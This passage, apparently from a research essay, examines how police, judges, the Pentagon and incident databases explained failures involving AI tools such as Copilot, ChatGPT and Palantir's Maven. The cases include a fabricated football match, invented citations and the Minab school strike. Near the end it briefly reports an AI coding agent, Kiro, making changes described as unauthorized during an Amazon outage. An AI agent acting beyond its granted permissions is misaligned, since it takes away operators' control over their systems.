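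The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it. Someone had used Copilot without authorization, and nobody had told him before the January hearing, although others in the force knew by then. But the committee had asked him about AI five weeks earlier, and it criticized his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity." A leader can therefore give a false explanation sincerely if he does not check it and his staff do not correct it.

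The later admission led some people to overstate Copilot's role in the ban. The advisory group decided on the ban on October 16, and the invented match first appeared in a report for its meeting on October 24. The match therefore cannot have caused the original decision, although the group was supposed to consider the issue afresh at the second meeting. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, set out this sequence in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026).

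Copilot may still have influenced the decision in another way. Violence around Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam was a major reason for the ban, and the committee found that some of the force's claims about it also came from an AI search. The force included those claims in an October 10 letter to the group's chair. Cooke found that officers did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group on October 16, but he thought the commanders would have had those inaccuracies in mind when they recommended the ban.

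People also made mistakes that did not involve Copilot. The force reported that the Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers, but Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors the number was 1,200. Guildford called the higher figure a "professional assumption." The force also claimed that 500 to 600 Maccabi fans had targeted Muslim communities. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told the committee that this figure came from adding about 400 fans in a casino to a much smaller group involved in the trouble. The force also said Maccabi fans had thrown people into a river, but Dutch police said the person in the water was a Maccabi fan.

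Cooke counted eight inaccuracies in the October 24 report, nearly all of which made the fans seem more dangerous. He attributed this pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that supports what one already believes. The force had also sent some of the material to the group without passing it through its own intelligence unit. These organizational causes explain more than Copilot does, because they account for the errors that had nothing to do with AI and for why nobody checked whether the match had taken place, which they could have done on any football website.

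Guildford retired in January and said that the "political and media frenzy" around him was harming the force, according to *IOPC will not rule out conduct investigations* (Jacques, 2026). In August the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), said it was investigating him, three other officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings, and that Guildford may have failed to make sure that anyone scrutinized the report properly. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings, but it covers people from the researcher to the top of the force, unlike the Israeli inquiries that Winter described.

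### Two federal judges

In July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public schools. His order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and referred to four people who did not appear in the record. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had earlier issued an opinion in a securities case that contained invented quotations and misstated how other courts had ruled. Lawyers in both cases spotted the errors, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Both judges removed the faulty documents from the public record, and Wingate called his errors "clerical."

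Judges Neals and Wingate did not publicly explain AI's role until Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them in October. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT without permission and that his chambers had released the opinion through "human error." Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order, and called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight." Both judges wrote that the document was an early draft that had skipped the usual review. Their wording on this point is nearly identical, so they may have used shared advice or a common draft.

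Bloomberg Government's *Judges Admit to AI Use After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025) reported that judges Wingate and Neals had blamed their staff's use of AI. They did, but both also admitted a failure of review. Wingate added that it was his job to make sure the cases he cited were real. Neither explained who had posted the draft, or whether he had read it before it went out under his name. Neals also acknowledged that he had told his staff about his ban on AI but had not put it in writing.

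Neals called the episode "unforeseeable," but it was foreseeable by the standard that Rubel and colleagues use, because American courts had been penalizing lawyers since 2023 for citing cases invented by AI. Grassley pointed out in a speech, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee as *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, that a lawyer cannot excuse a faulty brief by blaming a paralegal. The experiments about judges who take an AI's advice likewise suggest that the public will hold the judge responsible.

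The remedies addressed the organizational cause. Neals put his ban in writing and strengthened his review process. Wingate now has a second clerk review each draft and requires printed copies of every case it cites. These checks should catch invented cases whether they come from an AI or a careless clerk.

Grassley also worried that the errors came to light only because the parties in both cases had skilled lawyers. Someone who could not afford a lawyer might never have noticed them. The Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025) told him that it does not systematically track cases in which judges act over suspected AI use in court filings, so nobody knows how common such errors are.

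### What forced each correction

| Case | Technology | Early explanation | What forced a fuller one | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Accounting software | Sub-postmasters stole or lied | A civil lawsuit, then a public inquiry | 19 years |
| Exam grades | Statistical formula | A "mutant algorithm" | A parliamentary hearing | 1 week |
| Robodebt | Income averaging | Recipients had received too much | A test case, then a Royal Commission | 4 years |
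| West Midlands Police | Copilot | Social media scraping | A parliamentary committee and an inspectorate | 6 weeks |
| Judges' orders | ChatGPT and Perplexity | Clerical or inadvertent errors | Opposing lawyers, the press and a senator's letter | 3 months |

Press coverage contributed to most of these corrections but was rarely enough on its own. The Sunday Times questioned the police report in November 2025, and Grassley's letter to Wingate cited reporting by Mississippi Today, according to News From The States. Computer Weekly published sub-postmasters' complaints about Horizon in 2009, ten years before the High Court's ruling. Reporters could cast doubt on the official account, but they could not force the Post Office to hand over its error records.

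Questioning the person in charge did not work well either. The Home Affairs Committee asked Guildford about the match at two hearings, and he gave a wrong answer both times. He learned the truth while the force was responding to Cooke's inspectors, who interviewed 20 people and collected about 200 documents. One interviewee told them that the match was "an AI hallucination." An inquiry may therefore do better to start with the people who did the work.

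The delay also depended on who could check the error. Anyone could look up whether Maccabi had played West Ham, and any lawyer could look up a quotation, but showing that a Horizon shortfall was false required Fujitsu's records. Generative AI's fabrications are often easy to check, which may make them seem a bigger problem than they are compared with wrong scores from systems that outsiders can't inspect. If a welfare agency used a model to estimate fraud risk, the model's errors would probably be as hard to expose as Horizon's.

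### Losing office instead of customers

A retailer whose AI fails can lose customers, but a person on benefits can't take her claim to another welfare agency. In the cost model, S is therefore close to zero for most agencies, and taxpayers cover L. Officials can lose their jobs, however, so the timing of a correction matters to them. A minister who expects to change posts in two years gains by delaying an admission for three years. Morrison left the social services ministry in 2015 and was prime minister when the government conceded the test case.

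The risk of losing office was also uneven. In the exam grades case, two officials left while the minister stayed. Guildford did leave, but he had the final say on his force's recommendation, according to the home secretary's answer in *Valerie Questions Home Secretary Statement on West Midlands Police* (Vaz).

The judges have no customers and hold office for life unless Congress impeaches them, yet they removed the documents and said little for three months. This suggests that fear of losing office is not the main reason for evasive explanations. They answered Grassley within about two weeks, although his letter was not a subpoena. Embarrassment may explain both the silence and the answer, since staying silent became more embarrassing once a senator had asked in public.

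The difficulty of repair seems to explain the delays better than whether an organization was public or private. The judges, like Replit and Railway, could fix the problem quickly, since they needed only a new review procedure. The Post Office would have had to reopen hundreds of convictions, and the Australian government hundreds of thousands of debts. Both held out until they were losing in court. Five prominent cases can't establish this, and the Post Office is a poor test of the public-private difference because it is both a business and a public body.

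Agencies have one advantage over most firms in that voters can replace the people in charge with rivals who want the truth to come out. Australia's Labor Party promised a Royal Commission on Robodebt while in opposition and set one up within months of winning the 2022 election. Labor gained from an inquiry into its opponents' scheme, but that does not make the findings biased, because Holmes based them largely on the departments' documents and on sworn testimony.

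## Case reports from armed forces

Armed forces can classify their records, and the foreign civilians they harm rarely get a court hearing. By contrast, British police had to answer questions from a parliamentary committee, and the sub-postmasters eventually obtained Fujitsu's records through the courts. The main recent military case is an American missile strike on a school in Iran. The US government has not published its investigation, so most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed officials, satellite images and a United Nations inquiry.

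### Successive explanations for Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The UN's fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The school stood next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of the same compound.

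In March, President Donald Trump told reporters that he thought Iran had hit the school, because its munitions were "very inaccurate." If Iran had been responsible, the United States would have had nothing to explain. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, reports that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American missiles had hit the school. It isn't clear whether anyone had told Trump this before he spoke.

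Other people blamed AI. The military had planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the contractor Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combines satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield, and proposes which unit should attack a target and how. It also uses Anthropic's model Claude, which people quickly suspected because Anthropic and the Pentagon had just quarreled in public over its military use. By March 6, a local news outlet was reporting that an AI program had flagged the school from archived data, a claim that AI Productivity's *Pentagon Investigates Whether AI Targeting Error Led to Iran School Bombing* repeated.

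Reports conflict on Claude's role in choosing targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But in Channel 4 News's *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic says Claude did not draw up target lists. That denial protected Anthropic. The Pentagon had a motive to blame Claude, since it had labeled the model a supply chain risk during its dispute with Anthropic, but then it would have had to explain why it was using Claude to plan strikes.

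Unnamed officials blamed people instead. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the New York Times reported on March 11 that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States at fault, probably because of outdated targeting data. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reported that officials also thought AI was unlikely to be the cause. A week later, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, and blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists. He argued that an AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

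This explanation suited everyone with a stake in Maven. That same month, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record," a status meant to secure its funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that the system had supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Blaming thousands of analysts also meant that no individual had to answer for the strike.

In September, Bloomberg published the fullest account so far. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review described a series of preventable failures, including old intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and too much trust in Maven. Their explanation was mainly organizational, but some people retold it as if the officials had blamed the AI. Erfan (2026) headlined his newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, although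 the article lists all three failures and the Pentagon had published nothing.

Trump has since told Fox News that he doesn't think anybody will ever be able to say what happened. If people believe that, nobody has to answer for the strike, but the officials who spoke to Bloomberg had already described much of what happened.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The mistake began with old information in American databases, which listed the whole compound as a Revolutionary Guard facility. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances separated the school from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool had no connection to the official target database, so the note never reached the people who planned the strike.

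According to The Decoder, staff reviewed the building several times without updating its database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

Planners then entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on target lists that once took hours now took minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag old records and contradictions in the intelligence. Torpey writes that it is not clear why they expected this.

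No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site. Torpey reports that the military's teams for this work had shrunk by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. The staff of the Pentagon's main center for civilian protection fell from 40 to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept (2026).

Commanders can also order "target vetting," an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command ordered the vetting. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, so a reviewer might have found it within a few minutes.

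The database was wrong long before Maven used it, and planners without AI might have hit the school too. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data showing that Maven correctly identifies about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's lower accuracy probably didn't matter here, because the site came from an existing list.

Maven probably also contributed by giving some users false confidence that the data had been checked and by letting them approve targets faster. Suppose one database entry in 100 is out of date. A campaign that hits 100 targets on its first day will hit one wrong site on average, and a campaign that hits 1,000 will hit ten, unless checking increases too. Leaders chose to attack at that pace, but Maven made it easier.

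Attributing Maven's contribution to "overreliance" blames its users. That is fair if they were taught that Maven did not check the age of its data. If the training or the screen implied that every recommended target had passed such a check, whoever designed them deserves much of the blame. None of the public accounts describes what the users were taught or what they saw on the screen.

### Palantir's denial and its repair

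Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies," and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data's quality. Palantir is probably right about who is responsible for the data.

After the strike, however, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies and anything that would disqualify the target. The function has reportedly caught some anomalies. It was one of dozens of changes that Palantir, Central Command and the Pentagon's Maven office made, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The military also added more public information to its targeting process and tightened its checks on planned targets. Maven still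 cannot correct the official databases, so an old entry stays until a person changes it.

The repair shows that software could check for stale intelligence, so Palantir's denial was about how the contract divided the work, not about what was technically possible. The Pentagon could have asked for this check earlier, and Palantir could have offered it. The repair does not prove that Palantir was at fault in February. American courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of negligence or a defect, partly because doing so might discourage companies from making repairs.

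Victims' lawsuits pose little risk to Palantir. The Supreme Court set out the government contractor defense in 1988. It generally protects a supplier from liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not. Palantir's main risk is losing sales, as the cost model predicts for a vendor.

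So far there is little sign of that. On November 27, Poland signed a contract worth about $300 million for five years of access to Palantir's Maven software, as Weeks (2026) reports in *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software*. Palantir now promotes its technology as a way to protect civilians, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

### What the Pentagon has not published

Central Command received the results of an independent investigation in April. An official told CNN, in a report carried by the television station KEYT, that the command then needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers. The Pentagon also delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for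 months.

In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections, as DeCamp (2026) recounts in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. Congressman Jason Crow had asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to give a release date by October 26. As of October 23, the Pentagon had not announced one. In the closest thing to an official admission, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

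A complex failure can take months to investigate, so the official's reason for the delay may be true. But the organizational explanation is the most damaging for the Pentagon's leaders, because the cuts to civilian-harm staff happened under Hegseth. Officials who answer to him also control when the report comes out. Palantir may face questions too. According to TIME, its focus on civilian protection anticipates the challenge of a divided Washington.

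In September, without waiting for the Pentagon, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and that the United States had acted recklessly about the risk of hitting a civilian site. The finding concerns the failure to verify the target, which would be the same whether an analyst or Maven made the bad recommendation.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

An earlier case shows what published investigations can reveal. Patriot is an American air defense system that tracks and classifies objects by radar and can fire at them with or without an operator's approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft. On March 23 they hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Kevin Main and David Williams. On April 2 they hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing Nathan White.

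Early explanations of the first shootdown focused on identification. Allied aircraft carry a transponder that answers coded radio queries, and the Tornado's had not answered. That suggested a fault in the aircraft or a mistake by one of the crews.

The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The board thought the Tornado's transponder had probably failed, but it also listed several problems on the American side. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Its criteria were too broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just the ones Iraq was likely to have. The Patriot crew had been trained to recognize generic threats but not false alarms. Their battery was also working alone, without the communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture, and they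 had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion in 2005. It found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. Automatic operation makes sense against a heavy missile attack, when people cannot react fast enough. But in this war Iraq fired few missiles at areas Patriot defended, while allied aircraft flew tens of thousands of missions. The board recommended giving operators more control, which meant changing the software, the displays and the training.

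John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot missile system for the Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that automation had left crews supervising a system that was usually right. He also argued that their training relied on routine drills that did not prepare them to notice when it was wrong.

The second shootdown shows that human control can fail even when operators take precautions. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, describes how Patriot units had put their launchers on standby after the Tornado's loss so that they could not fire by accident. When the system misidentified White's aircraft as an incoming ballistic missile, an officer ordered a battery to make its launchers ready. Nobody gave an order to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired at the aircraft as soon as the launchers were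 ready.

Patriot misclassified aircraft that its radar had detected, while Maven passed on a label that people had failed to update. In both cases, staff trusted the system to do something it did not do reliably, and they had little time to check.

The victims also differed. Two of the three dead airmen were British, so an allied government had a reason to investigate and some access to the evidence. Iran has no such access to Central Command's records.

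### Whom the military protects

According to the theory section, a military that wants to keep a system will blame an operator, and the US Navy's inquiry into the cruiser USS Vincennes fits that prediction. In 1988 the ship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, attributes the shootdown mainly to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. The ship's Aegis combat system had labeled the airliner a fighter jet, and the crew accepted the label despite evidence against it. The Navy's investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that crew members under stress had misread its data. Both may be partly right, but blaming the crew protected an expensive system that the Navy was installing across its fleet.

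The Patriot reviews fit less well, since they faulted a system the Army wanted to keep and has kept. Minab falls in between. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg criticized how people used Maven but, as far as the public accounts show, not the software itself. Nobody has publicly named a junior officer or analyst as the culprit, so the prediction about rank is still untested.

Armed forces have some legitimate reasons to protect their systems. If the Pentagon published exactly what Maven checks, an enemy could learn how to deceive the system. Suspending a system during a war could endanger soldiers who depend on it. Commanders may worry that subordinates will hesitate in combat if every honest mistake ends a career. But armed forces can use the same arguments to hide decisions that would embarrass a commander or a minister.

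Torpey notes that several former senior officers now work for Palantir, some with high-level clearances at Central Command's headquarters. These ties may help the company understand what soldiers need, but they also give serving officers who hope for such a job a reason not to blame Palantir.

Secrecy lowers the risk of giving a false explanation. Suppose blaming an analyst does a defense ministry 10 units less harm than admitting that staff cuts were at fault, but being caught would do it 30 units of additional harm. The ministry then gains from the false explanation only if the chance of being caught is below one in three. If independent investigators had a 50% chance of exposing it, the ministry would lose by blaming the analyst, but if secrecy cut that chance to 10%, it would gain. At Minab, secrecy was only partly effective because officials talked to reporters.

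Sometimes there may be no evidence of whether AI played a part in a strike. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, investigated the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by an American airstrike in Iraq in February 2024. A senior official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, and the military later sent the family a letter of condolence. The military now says it cannot tell whether any particular strike relied on machine learning. Without such records, nobody can show whether AI contributed to his death.

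The gap also makes it hard to test Albergotti's suggestion that automated weapons might be safer overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia. Other changes in the campaign could have affected the results, and records of which strikes used AI would help separate the effects of AI from those of the other changes.

### Whether a human decision secures control

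Governments often respond to these worries by promising that a human will decide. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026, the United States and China reportedly went further and agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI.

The attack on Minab would probably have satisfied such a rule. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select targets on its own and that commanders decide whether to strike. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab, although this was his own assessment and not a finding of the investigation.

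Supporters of requiring a human decision can reply that somebody failed to do the job properly, which is a reason to enforce the requirement. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. A commander who must personally approve a strike can face punishment, which gives them a reason to demand better evidence. A person can also notice that a warning makes no sense. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more.

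People may also have prevented a disaster more recently. Torpey describes an analyst whose chatbot generated a false claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. The US military nearly boarded the ship but did not, apparently because somebody had doubts in time.

Crootof argues that putting a human in the loop is not a solution, because people defer to machines even when their job is to correct them. The experiments on manual modes suggest that people would still blame a commander who had only a few minutes per target, which would make that commander what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Hudson points out that the operator can also pass the blame on by saying the data arrived already ranked, while Palantir says it only supplies the platform and the Pentagon says the software only supports decisions.

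The disagreement is largely about working conditions, which a military can measure. If ten officers working around the clock had shared the approvals on the first day of the Iran war, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. That is long enough to search for a school's website but not to compare years of satellite images. A military could plant 20 errors in a training exercise, such as a hospital labeled as a barracks. If its officers caught 18 at a normal pace but only four at a wartime pace, their approval would provide little control during a war.

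An international agreement could set requirements for that review, such as a maximum age for satellite images and a record of who approved each strike and what they saw. China and the United States would find those rules harder to accept than a promise of human involvement, because checking compliance would mean opening secret records to a rival. Each side can easily make the promise, since an outsider cannot see whether an officer studied a target for an hour or approved it after five seconds.

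Even a careless human decision may not lead to legal accountability. Crootof explains that nobody is criminally liable for wartime acts unless someone acted willfully, and that neither international nor domestic law gives civilians a remedy for accidental harm. The UN mission's finding of recklessness could therefore matter, but no court has ruled on it. Crootof proposes a system to compensate civilians harmed in war, including by accident. If a government had to pay whether the fault lay with an analyst, a commander or Maven, it would gain less from choosing which one to blame and more from preventing another strike on a school.

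## What incident reports record and leave out

A government cannot compensate people for an AI failure that nobody recorded. To make a record, someone has to notice the failure, decide whether it counts as an AI incident, assign a cause and file a report. The people who do this often have something to lose, and even honest ones can leave out important information.

### From the event to the record

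The bank in the loan example could easily have missed its wrong refusals, because its accounts show a borrower who defaults but not an applicant it refused who would have repaid. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar gap in hospitals. If physicians find an AI triage tool useless, they may ignore it, and nobody reports a malfunction.

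Other faults are visible only across many cases. If a tool gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of having a disease, it may still be working well, because one in five patients given that estimate should be healthy. If it gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, it is badly calibrated, but a report on any one of them would not reveal that.

Suppose an employee does notice the refusals, and the bank keeps a register of AI incidents. If her manager decides that the loan officer was careless, the case goes into the officer's personnel file instead of the register. This can badly distort comparisons between banks. Say two banks use the same model and each finds 40 wrong refusals. The first attributes 35 of them to human error and registers only the other five as AI incidents, while the second registers all 40. Anyone comparing the two registers would think the first bank's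 model was eight times safer.

If the manager writes "AI error" instead, a reader of the register would learn that the model's scores were wrong, but not that the bank's own procedures discouraged officers from overruling them.

A definition can settle the matter before anything happens. *The effect of low-intensity pulsed ultrasound (LIPUS)* is the protocol for a trial of a device that treats fractures that have failed to heal. It involves no AI, but its definition of an incident shows the difficulty. The definition includes mistakes that result from the device's ergonomics. It excludes human errors that result from causes such as fatigue or lack of instruction, if the device had no defect. When a tired nurse misreads a cluttered screen, the mistake is an incident if the investigator blames the screen, but not if the investigator blames her fatigue. (The trial has a separate category for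 harm from user error, so it would not lose the event entirely.)

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes a fuller record for hospitals. Clinicians would write down the AI's output, what a safe output would have been, what they did next and how someone detected the problem. A panel from several disciplines would then classify the event and track the corrective action. Under the proposal, investigators should evaluate the tool together with the people and workflow around it. At the bank, a workflow review should uncover the five-minute files.

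An organization can also investigate a failure thoroughly without sharing its findings. Amazon reviews failures like the Kiro outage in an internal "Correction of Error" process, but other companies that use Kiro cannot read the results.

### Why looking for failures can be costly

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, pointed out that making companies liable for their employees' crimes can discourage the companies from looking for those crimes. The same logic applies to AI failures.

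Suppose a company's AI causes ten failures a year, and outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering each one. If the company pays $1 million for each failure they discover, it expects to pay 10 × 0.2 × $1 million = $2 million a year.

The company then starts to monitor the AI, which prevents three of the ten failures. Monitoring also finds half of the remaining seven, and the law requires the company to report what it finds. Outsiders still discover 20% of the rest, so the chance that a remaining failure comes to light is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60%. The company expects to pay 7 × 0.6 × $1 million = $4.2 million, more than twice as much as without monitoring, even though fewer people suffer harm.

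In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) distinguish measures that only prevent wrongdoing from those that also make it easier to detect. Limits on what an AI agent can delete only prevent failures, so a company liable for every failure has good reason to set them. Reviewing the agent's logs also exposes the failures that still happen, so the same liability can discourage the review. Arlen and Kraakman wrote mainly about deliberate wrongdoing, but they argue that the same basic liability structure suits accidents subject to strict liability. Hamdani and Klement add that very harsh penalties on a whole professional firm might discourage monitoring within it.

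The obvious remedy is to charge less for failures that a company reports itself. Let *r* be the penalty for a reported failure, in millions of dollars, and suppose that monitoring costs $200,000 a year. The company expects to report 3.5 failures and to pay the full penalty for the 0.7 that outsiders discover. Monitoring is then worthwhile if

3.5*r* + 0.7 + 0.2 < 2

This requires *r* to be below about 0.314, so the credit for self-reporting must be at least 69%.

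With a 70% credit, the company would monitor for failures but not report them. Once it has found a failure, it can break the law and keep quiet. Outsiders would discover the failure only 20% of the time, so silence would cost an expected $200,000, compared with $300,000 for reporting. For reporting to cost less than silence, either the credit has to exceed 80% or the penalty for hiding a known failure has to rise. With a $2 million penalty, silence would cost an expected $400,000, so the company would do better to report.

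Such a large credit lets the company sell its product for less than the product costs society. If each failure does $1 million of harm, the remaining seven cost other people $7 million, but the company pays only $1.75 million in penalties. Arlen and Kraakman prefer high penalties that are reduced for firms that monitor and report, but still make those firms pay for all the harm they cause. With a 60% chance of detection, the reduced penalty would be $1 million ÷ 0.6, or about $1.67 million per failure. To make monitoring worthwhile, the penalty for a company that does not monitor would have to exceed $3.6 million per failure. The penalty for hiding a known failure would have to exceed $8.3 million. Small companies might go bankrupt before paying such sums.

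A regulator can reduce a fine, but it can't stop customers from leaving when they read the report. Lost sales were by far the largest cost for the vendor in the outage example. A promise of confidentiality might therefore do more than a smaller fine to persuade vendors to report.

### Two databases and one missile strike

A failure can enter a public database without any report from the company, because two of the main databases rely largely on news coverage. For its database, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, uses language models to sort news events into incidents and hazards, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI directly or indirectly led to harm. A hazard is an event in which it plausibly could lead to harm. If articles about the same event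 get different labels, the event gets the most common one. Another model writes a summary from three of the articles, whose accuracy the OECD does not verify.

At least five of the monitor's entries cover the strike on the school in Minab. The summary in OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* attributes the fatal error to a military AI system, "reportedly Claude," and puts the death toll at 165 to 180. But the entry is labeled a "hazard," and the explanation below the label says that no harm had occurred. The voting rule probably produced this contradiction. Only one of the six linked articles described a fatal targeting error involving Claude, and three articles labeled "hazard" outvoted it. Those three were about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and possible future misuse of AI.

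The other entries differ about which AI was involved. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) and *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* name Maven but not Claude. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026) names Claude and treats the strike as an AI incident "despite uncertainty about the exact use." The OECD's *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* (2026) combines the strike with a story about finding mines in the Strait of Hormuz, and refers to an "AI-enabled target recognition error." The public accounts of the Pentagon's review do not support that description, since the school was already on an outdated list. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has admitted he does not know how Claude was used, according to The Next Web (2026).

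The monitor's method also explains why one strike has so many entries. It adds articles to an entry for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. The monitor writes each summary when it creates the entry, so the entries from the spring leave out what officials told Bloomberg in September. Only one of the five summaries mentions outdated data, and none mentions the cuts to the staff who might have caught the mistake.

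The AI Incident Database uses human editors. In *Incident 1492*, editor Daniel Atherton wrote that an AI targeting system was "reportedly implicated" in the strike and mentioned possible reliance on outdated target data. He listed the American military as the deployer, and Palantir and Anthropic as the developers. This is a much better record, but the database also has a field for whoever or whatever the sources present as the main cause, and an automatic classifier entered "AI" there. A researcher who downloads only that field will miss the deployer's part in the failure.

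In AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026), on the Kiro outage, the classifier again entered only "AI" as the main cause, although the editor gives both the employees' account and Amazon's and links to Amazon's statement. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) mentions Amazon's explanation of user error but calls the agent's actions "central to the events." It also calls Kiro's changes "unauthorized," although Amazon and its employees agreed that the permissions were too broad. A reader would suspect that the agent disobeyed and might never ask who set the permissions.

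Both databases included the outage even though Amazon said AI was not the cause, but only because employees had talked to the Financial Times. Otherwise, Amazon would have had no public claim to rebut, and the databases would probably have had no entry.

For the same reason, the number of entries doesn't reliably measure how often AI fails. In *AI Incident Roundup*, the editor, Atherton (2026), reports adding 148 incidents from May to July 2026 and warns that clusters partly reflect what he chose to research. Many of the new entries came from Kosovo because reports of manipulated election videos had led him to search the local press and work backward. Of the 148 incidents, 27 concerned scams and only eight fell into a category that includes automated decisions by institutions. Angry scam victims talk to reporters, but people may never learn that a model was wrong to refuse them a loan or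 a benefit. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) finds that some themes receive a shrinking share of coverage, which may only mean that journalists have turned to other topics.

### What device makers tell the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires makers of medical devices to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they recurred. User error counts as a possible contributing factor, so a manufacturer that blames the user may still have to file a report.

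*From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 of these reports on devices that use machine learning, 16% of which described actual harm. The analysts attributed 248 reports to problems with the device and 18 to problems with how people used it. But ten of the 18 use problems harmed a patient (56%), compared with 33 of the 248 device problems (13%).

Only 25 of the 266 device reports involved errors by an AI algorithm. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the reports, many of them about mechanical faults. Manufacturers filed 241 of the reports, so most of the accounts came from a party with an interest in the result.

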